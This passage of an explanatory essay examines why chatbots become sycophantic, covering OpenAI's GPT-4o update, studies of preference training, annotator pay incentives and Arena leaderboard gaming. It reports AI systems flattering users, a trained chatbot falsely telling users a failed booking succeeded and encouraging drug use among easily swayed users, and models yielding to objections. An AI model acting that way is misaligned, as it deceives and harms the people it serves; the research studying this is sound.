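| Both changes | 41.7% | 0.633 | 0.667 |

Engineers who test each change separately will find that honest answers still score higher than flattering ones. The order reverses only when they combine the changes, even though the quality signal stays the same. This matches OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own. In real training the shift is more gradual, because scores vary between questions and flattery becomes the higher-scoring answer to some questions before others.

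The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's flattery because OpenAI judged the results partly by users' thumbs ratings, and training partly on those ratings had helped cause the flattery. If users like flattery, they reward it in both training and testing. The expert testers provided a more independent measurement, but OpenAI overruled them.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 typical users would include about seven of them. Even if a new version badly harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly move.

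### Do people prefer a chatbot that flatters them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

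Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) asked 800 people in the United States to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot, built on GPT-4o, to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

People who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, participants who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much.

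The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. One chatbot approved of what participants had done and the other condemned it, so some of the difference may come from a dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval. A lab can also train a chatbot to disagree tactfully, and users might like that nearly as much as flattery.

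Participants also only said that they would come back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) measured whether people did. The researchers worked at Chai Research, which runs social chatbots, and trained a reward model on signals from users' conversations. The chatbot produced several candidates for each reply, and the system discarded those the reward model scored low. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%.

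Chai's experiment shows that training on user behaviour can bring people back, but it doesn't show that flattery was the reason, since the replies may have been more entertaining. Chai also said openly that it wanted engagement, so its incentive didn't diverge from its stated goal. OpenAI, by contrast, explicitly discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

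### What training does with that preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They start from a standard description of reinforcement learning, in which the chance of each answer $y$ after training is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the chance of answer $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer gets a reward 1 point higher than every correcting answer, training with $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 40%, and $\beta = 2$ raises it to 65%. If correcting answers get the higher reward instead, again by 1 point, training with $\beta = 1$ cuts agreement to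 8%. If the untrained model never agrees with the false belief, agreement stays at 0% after training.

Training can therefore turn a modest bias among raters into a much stronger tendency in the chatbot. To see how often reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers drew more candidate replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after full preference training than before it.

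These were public reward models, and the labs' private ones may be better or worse. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief may mark down an answer that corrects it, while a paid annotator may not share the belief. If the conjecture is right, thumbs ratings are a particularly risky source of training data, because ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions.

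A lab can correct the bias by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at its original 20%. The lab would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the model might learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Some sycophancy has nothing to do with users' ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Models trained only to continue text already shifted towards an answer when the prompt contained a claim that it was correct, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But they mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected. Every version with further training gave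 in to objections more often than the model it started from.

Two of the model families, OLMo and Tülu, come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. They gave in too, so a developer doesn't need a profit motive to produce a chatbot that backs down under pressure. (Non-profits do sometimes train on answers or judgements from commercial chatbots, which could pass the habit on.)

### When some users are easier to please than others

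User ratings appeal to labs partly because they are free, while annotators cost money. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if a lab relied heavily on such ratings. They took a small Meta model that already had safety training, let it talk to users simulated by a second language model, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations those users liked or disliked.

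In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded.

In another scenario, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges such as drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It identified them from background details in the conversation, such as being described as gullible, though the effect didn't depend on that description. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

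Safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

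The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but provides little evidence of how often that happens in real products. The researchers designed the scenarios so that bad behaviour earned good ratings, and they used no other reward signals. OpenAI combines several signals, one of which restrained sycophancy until the April update weakened it.

### What OpenAI measures

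OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because staff were used to judging their work by how impressive the technology was. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the version that OpenAI launched.

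OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful to them. This is often true, since someone who gets working code from a chatbot will probably use it again. But when OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but a high return rate still doesn't show that users are doing well.

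The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day. OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o, a method staff called "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on the choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

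This is better evidence about motive than the April update alone, because it suggests OpenAI knew the signals were making GPT-4o more popular but not more capable. But science tests don't measure whether an answer is clear or kind, and user preferences may have improved those qualities.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, had tested several years earlier how its technology responded to questions about eating disorders and suicide. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

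### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI said in its first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily and to let them choose between several personalities. A few days later it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give expert testers more influence, let volunteers try some updates early, and explain even small changes along with their known limitations. It also said it would block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

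OpenAI kept some of the promises that outsiders can check. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. By late November users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

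OpenAI's promise to block launches despite good A/B results is harder to check, because outsiders learn of a blocked launch only if the company announces it. They also can't see how much weight OpenAI now gives thumbs ratings or how it measures long-term satisfaction.

The pressure to increase usage continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

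ChatGPT then missed a separate target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Palazzolo and Drew, in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Dip; Why Agents Are Hard to Evaluate*, trace the slowdown in growth to GPT-5's release, after which users complained about its personality and its smaller-than-expected gain in ability. Less flattery may therefore have cost OpenAI some growth, but these figures don't distinguish that effect from the effects of competition or disappointment with the model's abilities.

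### How advertising changes the incentive

A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays the same however much they chat, but the lab pays for the computing power to answer each extra message. Suppose each answer costs half a cent, and a more flattering model raises a person's use from 10 messages a day to 12. With only the fixed fee, the two extra messages cost the lab 1 cent a day. If each message also earns 1 cent from advertising, they bring the lab a net gain of 1 cent a day.

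Advertising makes every additional conversation profitable, as long as the ads bring in more than the answers cost. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to flatter but don't remove it, because a flattered user may be less likely to cancel. Hagiu and Jullien similarly found that platforms that charge for access have weaker reasons to misdirect people.

Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore willing to postpone revenue when it thought the product was falling behind. ChatGPT has since started carrying advertising, so OpenAI's income now depends more directly on usage. This is evidence that OpenAI has a stronger incentive to increase usage, but only a change in the model's behaviour would show that it had acted on that incentive.

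### The states' lawsuits

State officials have looked into AI companies' motives. In December 2025, a group of attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional" answers. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about its advertising practices, its methods for keeping users engaged, and sycophancy, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*.

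Florida sued OpenAI the same month. According to PPC Land, its complaint cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because "yes" may have been the right answer to most of the questions. Cheng and colleagues' comparison with human advisers is more informative.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking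 agents'* (2026) reports that officials called the company's conduct a reckless pursuit of profit. California sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

In response to the October suits, OpenAI cited its parental controls, reminders to take breaks and "industry-leading age-specific protections", as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. It said no system can be perfect and it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The response doesn't address the allegation that flattery served engagement, though Wong's earlier comment about returning users comes closer to answering it.

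The states could win without proving that allegation. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT was safe and it wasn't, the claim could be deceptive whatever the reason for the flattery. The suits may still produce useful evidence, because the states can demand internal documents. The most relevant would be records of how staff chose the weights on user feedback and how they expected those weights to affect usage.

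### Incentive or mistake?

OpenAI's incentive to raise usage is well documented, and the company concluded that the April update made ChatGPT worse. It is much harder to show that the incentive caused the update.

The launch decision suggests commercial influence, because OpenAI put users' approval, which was closer to its revenue, ahead of expert testers' concerns. But a lab with no interest in revenue might have done the same, since it is sensible to care whether users like a product and the testers' objection was vague. This explanation is weaker if, as the three employees said, the testers had identified the problem as sycophancy.

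OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is also ambiguous. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so the idea was available. A company might neglect a test because it could delay popular updates, or because its staff are busy and don't expect trouble.

The quick withdrawal is weak evidence of good faith, because a company that cared only about profit would probably have done the same. Users were publicly mocking ChatGPT, which had told one of them that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. An operator gains from flattery only while users don't notice it or don't mind it, and here the most vocal users noticed and objected.

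The milder flattery in the March version is more revealing. OpenAI withdrew the embarrassing version within days, but GPT-4o remained the default for more than three months after OpenAI restored the March version. A commercial incentive would produce this difference, because the company would be quicker to fix flattery that drove users away than flattery that kept them. The delay could also have an innocent explanation, since the March version was better at maths, science and coding, and training a replacement takes time. Two cases are also too few to establish a pattern.

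OpenAI made GPT-5, a less flattering model, the default for everyone, although its own tests had shown that people returned more often to a flattering one. This is evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that companies choose whichever model increases usage. OpenAI may have wanted to protect vulnerable users, or it may have feared that lawsuits and lost trust would cost more than the extra usage was worth.

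I think the most likely explanation is that OpenAI relied on a measure that served both its revenue and its idea of quality, and had little reason to look for cases where the two conflicted. Its engineers could have made the chatbot sycophantic without intending to, just by keeping the changes that users liked.

Advertising offers a better test because it strengthens the incentive only for some users. An investigator could put the same questions to the version of ChatGPT that carries advertisements and to the versions OpenAI sells to businesses, before and after the advertisements began. If sycophancy rose only where OpenAI earned money from longer conversations, the rise would be unlikely to be a mistake. If sycophancy stayed the same everywhere, the result would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI may train one model for all its customers.

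## What are paid raters and their employers rewarded for?

AI labs also pay people to judge answers. These raters may have less reason than ChatGPT's users to reward flattery. But they want to get paid and their employers want to keep their contracts, and neither outcome depends directly on how good the chatbot is.

Garrett Lord, chief executive of the data company Handshake, estimated that each leading lab was spending around $1 billion a year on human data (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). Lord benefits if the market looks big, but his estimate is plausible because Handshake's own annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion by April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

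### From the lab to the annotator

A lab usually buys judgements from a data company, which finds annotators itself or through another firm.

| | What it earns money from | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The finished model | The labels, and how the model does on tests | Who did the work, and how carefully |
| Data company | Labels that the lab accepts | Annotators' speed and how often they agree | Whether the labels improved the model |
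| Recruiter or subcontractor | Workers or finished tasks | CVs and interviews | What the lab does with the work |
| Annotator | Hours worked or tasks accepted | The answers, and their own doubts about them | Who the client is |

Only the annotator knows whether a label came from careful reading or a guess.

Paid raters with little job security have a good reason not to argue with a reviewer about which answer is better. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article from 凤凰网 about people who train AI, describes one such worker, a writer it calls Katya. After AI had partly automated her field, she answered a recruiter's advertisement and ended up at Mercor, a large data company, where managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Her project stopped after two days, and Mercor soon cancelled it. The next offer came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction, and she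 worked until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the article, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

Pay has risen sharply. Scale AI, which supplied many of the annotators for NVIDIA's dataset, started out paying workers in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines pennies per task, according to Perrigo. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that by late 2026 data companies were offering professionals $100 an hour or more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports advertisements offering lawyers up to $400. Higher pay attracts better-qualified people and gives them more to lose if a reviewer catches them cheating, but it also makes inventing a qualification more tempting.

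### How pay shapes a label

Suppose a data company pays $2 for each label it accepts. Three annotators compare the same two answers, and the company rejects a label if both other annotators disagree with it. Answer A is short and correct, while answer B is longer and contains a mistake that takes some effort to find. One annotator finds the mistake but thinks each of the others has a 70% chance of choosing B.

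If she honestly chooses A, the company rejects her label when both of the others choose B, which happens 49% of the time, so she earns $1.02 on average. If she chooses B, the company rejects her label 9% of the time, and she earns $1.82 on average.

She faces this choice only on pairs where her honest view differs from the likely majority's. If that happens on a fifth of pairs, she earns an average of $1.66 per pair by answering honestly, about 9% less than by guessing the majority every time. Speed makes a much bigger difference. If careful reading takes ten minutes and a guess takes four, she earns about $10 an hour for honest work and $27 for guessing. Even if the company accepted every label, she would earn $12 an hour for honest work and $30 for guessing, so dropping the agreement rule wouldn't fix the problem.

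Guessing the majority answer also makes the data look better by raising agreement. Three honest annotators who each have a 70% chance of choosing B will all agree only 37% of the time, while three who guess the majority will always agree. The reward model then learns the wrong strength of preference. With an honest 70–30 split, the Bradley-Terry formula puts B's score 0.85 above A's. With unanimous votes for B, a larger gap always fits the data better, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until something else stops it.

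High agreement between raters is therefore weak evidence of good labels. A data company that knows its client discards outlying scores has a reason to discourage them, though NVIDIA's filtering of such scores doesn't mean that anyone lost pay for disagreeing.

Paying by the hour removes the reward for rushing but rewards looking busy. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer before she could start. Such software can show that a rater has the right window open, but not whether they are thinking about its contents.

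Raters also work from written instructions that reflect the client's preferences. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents that Scale had left open to anyone with the link, including at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects. If a manual calls for short answers, a rater who likes long ones should still mark the short one as better. The lab may have sensible reasons for the rule, which also makes the labels more consistent. But some of the agreement between raters then comes from following the same manual, and an outsider who sees only the labels can't tell how much.

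### Spam on a Google project

The most detailed allegations of bad work concern Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that trained Google's AI and was supposed to use people with relevant expertise. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with spam, which the documents describe as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said Scale often paid for this work, and that nobody checked whether people had the degrees the client required. Some of the spammers Scale removed got back in by disguising their location.

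Scale called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be largely true, because the documents describe what contributors submitted, not what Google received. Verdict, citing Reuters, reported that Google, Scale's largest client, spent $150 million with the company in 2024 and had set aside $200 million for 2025. Google would probably not have planned to spend more if it had been receiving a lot of gibberish, but it might have missed subtler mistakes or decided the data was worth buying anyway.

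Scale's incentive to remove spam depends on how likely the client is to notice it. Suppose a lab pays $30 for a label and the annotator gets $10. If the data company finds that the label is worthless and pays a second annotator $10 to replace it, its margin falls from $20 to $10. If it delivers the worthless label instead, it keeps the $20 unless the lab notices and refuses to pay, in which case it loses the $10 it paid the annotator. Replacing the label is more profitable only if the lab has a better than one in three chance of noticing. If the lab would also withdraw future orders worth $60 in profit, that threshold falls to one in nine. Google provided about 17% of Scale's revenue in 2024, so Scale had a lot to lose by delivering spam that Google could recognise.

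Labels written by a chatbot are harder to recognise than gibberish. Scale's supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions come from a chatbot, and a detector catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the human ones. It will flag 125 submissions, 45 of them written by people. The exposed files marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and showed that Scale had banned some people by mistake.

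A more serious allegation is that Scale misrepresented who did the work. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a fiercely critical blog post, cites an investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored in reporting that Scale recruited thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while people on minimal wages kept doing the work. If that's right, Scale was using credentials as advertising, which works because a client can count the PhDs a company has recruited more easily than it can find out who wrote a particular label.

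### When a competitor owns part of the data company

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta competes with the labs that were then Scale's biggest customers, so the deal created two conflicts of interest. Meta could gain from learning what data its rivals were buying and from Scale giving them its weaker annotators.

The rivals seem to have worried mainly about secrecy. Lord compared the situation to a carmaker letting a competitor watch its production line. Google planned to leave, and Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI considered it, according to Verdict. Scale said it protected customers' data just as it had before and that smaller competitors were spreading false claims. Those competitors profited from the alarm, since Lord said demand for Handshake's services had "tripled overnight".

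OpenAI's departure is harder to interpret. Its finance chief first said that the company intended to keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, had begun doing so before the deal, and needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). So OpenAI may have been leaving over quality, even though the ownership conflict had become the obvious explanation.

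Meta's stake carries no votes, but Wang is now both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). The conflict therefore remains, though there is no public evidence that Scale passed rivals' secrets to Meta or did worse work for those rivals. The suspicion still hurt Scale's business. Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that in early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI labs and said it was still investing in that business.

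### Mercor's growth and its breach

Mercor was among the companies that gained from Scale's troubles. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation thirteen months earlier. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that, according to co-chief executive Brendan Foody, the company's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) notes that Mercor reports gross revenue, which presumably includes the money it pays its experts.

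Mercor grew this fast despite a serious security failure. In spring 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a software library that Mercor and thousands of other companies used. Mercor confirmed a breach, and a hacking gang claimed to have up to four terabytes of its data, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports. At least seven class actions followed over the exposure of annotators' data, such as biometrics and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

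Labs reacted within days or weeks to Meta's stake and Mercor's breach, while the spam on Google's project reportedly went on for about a year. The comparison is rough, because Google may have complained privately. But a lab can learn about a leak from the news, whereas it has to look for bad labels.

Mercor also has a conflict of interest that doesn't depend on who owns it. It now builds custom tests of AI agents for ordinary businesses and sells the training that improves the agents' scores, so it earns more when its own tests show that an agent isn't ready. Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) presents the combination of testing and training as an advantage because the test results help determine where more training is needed, which may well be true.

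### Expert rubrics and AI judges

On Katya's first project, she and hundreds of others wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list, called a rubric, of what made the answer ideal. According to 凤凰网, labs turned to rubrics because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough. Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. Labs have spent billions of dollars on rubrics to create similar checks for other professions.

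Once a rubric exists, an AI judge can apply it to any number of answers. For a legal memo, a lawyer might write a rubric that gives 5 points for spotting a missed deadline, 3 for citing the right statute and 2 for clear writing. A memo that does everything except spot the deadline scores 5 out of 10, however confident it sounds.

This removes the annotator's temptation to guess what other people will choose, but each expert's mistakes matter more. One careless vote among 10,000 hardly affects a reward model, whereas if the lawyer forgets to award points for admitting uncertainty, the judge will repeat the omission in all 10,000 answers it marks. Experts also need a reviewer to approve their rubrics, so they may prefer criteria that are easy to defend, such as citing a statute, over criteria that depend on judgement.

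An AI judge isn't paid, so it has no incentive to rush. It can still have biases from its training data, including the bias toward agreeable answers that Shapira and colleagues found in public reward models. The choice of judge is also another setting the lab can adjust until the results look right.

### When would a lab catch bad work?

Labs have a good answer to much of this, because they use the data they buy and bad data gives them a worse model. A lab that buys bad labels may waste an expensive training run, a far greater loss than a shopper suffers from trusting a fake review. Labs can also test a batch of labels by training one version of a model with them and another without.

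Meta's experience supports this argument. Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* reports that, a few months after the deal, several sources said researchers in Meta's own AI lab considered Scale's data low quality and preferred to work with the data companies Mercor and Surge. The sources were anonymous, but Meta had invested $14.3 billion in Scale and so had reason to think well of it. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta was also assigning its own engineers to label data. These engineers don't share the data company's incentives, but those who resent the assignment may not be careful raters either.

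The argument is strongest where checking is cheap, as with gibberish or code that doesn't run, and much weaker for expert judgement. A rubric that takes a $400-an-hour lawyer three hours costs $1,200, and having a second lawyer write one independently doubles that. If the two lawyers disagree, the lab has to pay a third or decide for itself. The second rubric also won't reveal mistakes that both lawyers make because they followed the same manual.

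Labs have the least reason to catch annotators' mistakes that help them commercially. If annotators consistently prefer warm, wrong answers to blunt, correct ones, a model trained on their ratings may do worse on tests of accuracy, but users may like it more. If a batch of labels had made GPT-4o more flattering without making it worse at maths or coding, the model could have passed all of OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025.

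## Can a leaderboard stay neutral when the labs it ranks pay it?

Public rankings give buyers a judgement of chatbots that doesn't come from the labs that make them. The most influential one, Arena, began in 2023 as a university research project funded by donations. It is now a company that gets some of its income from the labs it ranks.

### From a vote to a rank

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to its visitors' votes, which can include ties, and converts the results to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 20 points above should win 53%.

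Small differences in score are often luck, so Arena also calculates a margin of error for each model. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better after allowing for those margins. If three models lead with nearly equal scores, all three rank first.

The founders' paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But visitors judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters' bias towards agreeable answers is strongest there. According to Arena's FAQ, the formula can also adjust for an answer's style. It would be much harder to adjust for visitors who are wrong and don't want to be corrected.

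Anybody can vote on Arena, so a lab or its fans can try to rig the result. Arena hides the model's name, so they have to recognise the model and then vote for it whatever it writes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Huang and others showing that attackers can do both with few resources.

Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally good opponents. Adding 100 rigged wins would raise its score by 11 points. If the model appears in one battle in ten, the attacker needs about 1,000 battles to cast those votes. Arena tries to prevent this with bot checks, limits on votes from each internet address, and software that looks for malicious users. But it also tells labs when a test of their model begins and under what codename, which would help a lab that wanted to cheat. Singh and colleagues didn't investigate whether any lab has done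 so.

### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

The study is mainly about what Arena itself allowed. It draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 public models from 42 developers. Eight of its 13 authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks, and the project began after Cohere noticed that one of its models seemed to appear in too few battles. The paper discloses all this. Cohere's interest in the rankings is a reason to check the claims carefully, though a company without that interest might never have investigated.

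To find private tests, the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 with a script that prompted the models to identify themselves. They attributed 10 codenamed models to Google, 7 to Amazon and 27 to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found 16 more from Meta on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate, because a model can misidentify its maker, and 7 of Meta's 27 attributions rest on four or fewer answers each.

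Singh and colleagues concluded that only a few favoured labs knew they could test many versions in private and release the one with the best score.

They also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. This data is valuable to labs. A lab that runs its own model receives every question visitors send to that model, while a lab whose model someone else hosts might have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

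Part of the imbalance comes from how often Arena shows each model. On their busiest days, one model from OpenAI and one from Google each appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers collected, compared with about 3% for any model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Those peaks exaggerate the usual difference, since OpenAI's came from only 100 battles on the day after it released GPT-4.5. Arena also shows the newest and best models more often because visitors want to try them.

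Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, averaging ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They describe all 205 as silent removals. But their percentages for each type of model add up to 205 only if that total includes about 38 officially retired models, which still leaves about 167 silent removals. Nearly 90% of the open models were inactive, compared with 80% of the proprietary ones.

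Removing a model can distort the scores of the remaining models, because the questions visitors ask change over time. Questions in Russian, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In one of the study's simulations, model D beat model B only 10% of the time on one kind of task but 80% on another. When D was removed before the second kind became common, the final ranking put B and C too high and A and D too low.

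The researchers also tested whether Arena's data help a lab climb the ranking. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of material, with conversations from Arena making up none, 30% or 70% of it. Each copy then answered 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a small Meta model:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena's questions | Score on a general knowledge test |
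|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If visitors voted as GPT-4o did, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would correspond to about 200 points on Arena's scale. The model didn't do better on general knowledge. One reason for the gain may be that visitors repeat questions. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Another reason may be that Arena's conversations are better training data for a chatbot than the material they replaced.

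### The best of 27

Private testing can raise a lab's published score through luck alone. After $n$ votes against equally good opponents, a model's score has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the true score) of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. With 1,200 votes, that is 10 points.

Suppose a lab tests 27 variants that all have a true score of 1300, with a standard error of 10. Some will score above 1300 and some below, and the highest will average

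$$1300 + 10 \times E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_{27})] \approx 1300 + 10 \times 2.0 = 1320$$

where each $Z$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a rival has a better model, with a true score of 1310, but tests it only once, the lab with 27 tries will still come out ahead about 80% of the time.

The advantage shrinks as new people vote on the released model, because their votes aren't affected by the earlier luck. Adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,200 reduces the average error from 20 points to 7.5, and adding 10,800 reduces it to 2. But a lab announces its rank at launch, when the error is largest.

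Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores typically differ from the average by 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the best of 27 will score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points are real, because the lab has found a version that visitors prefer, and the other 9 are luck. Singh and colleagues count all 45 as bias. That makes sense as a measure of the advantage over a lab that gets one try, but it doesn't mean the released model's score overstates its ability to win votes by 45 points.

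### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered most of these claims one by one. Some of the disagreements are about what happened and others about what a leaderboard ought to do:

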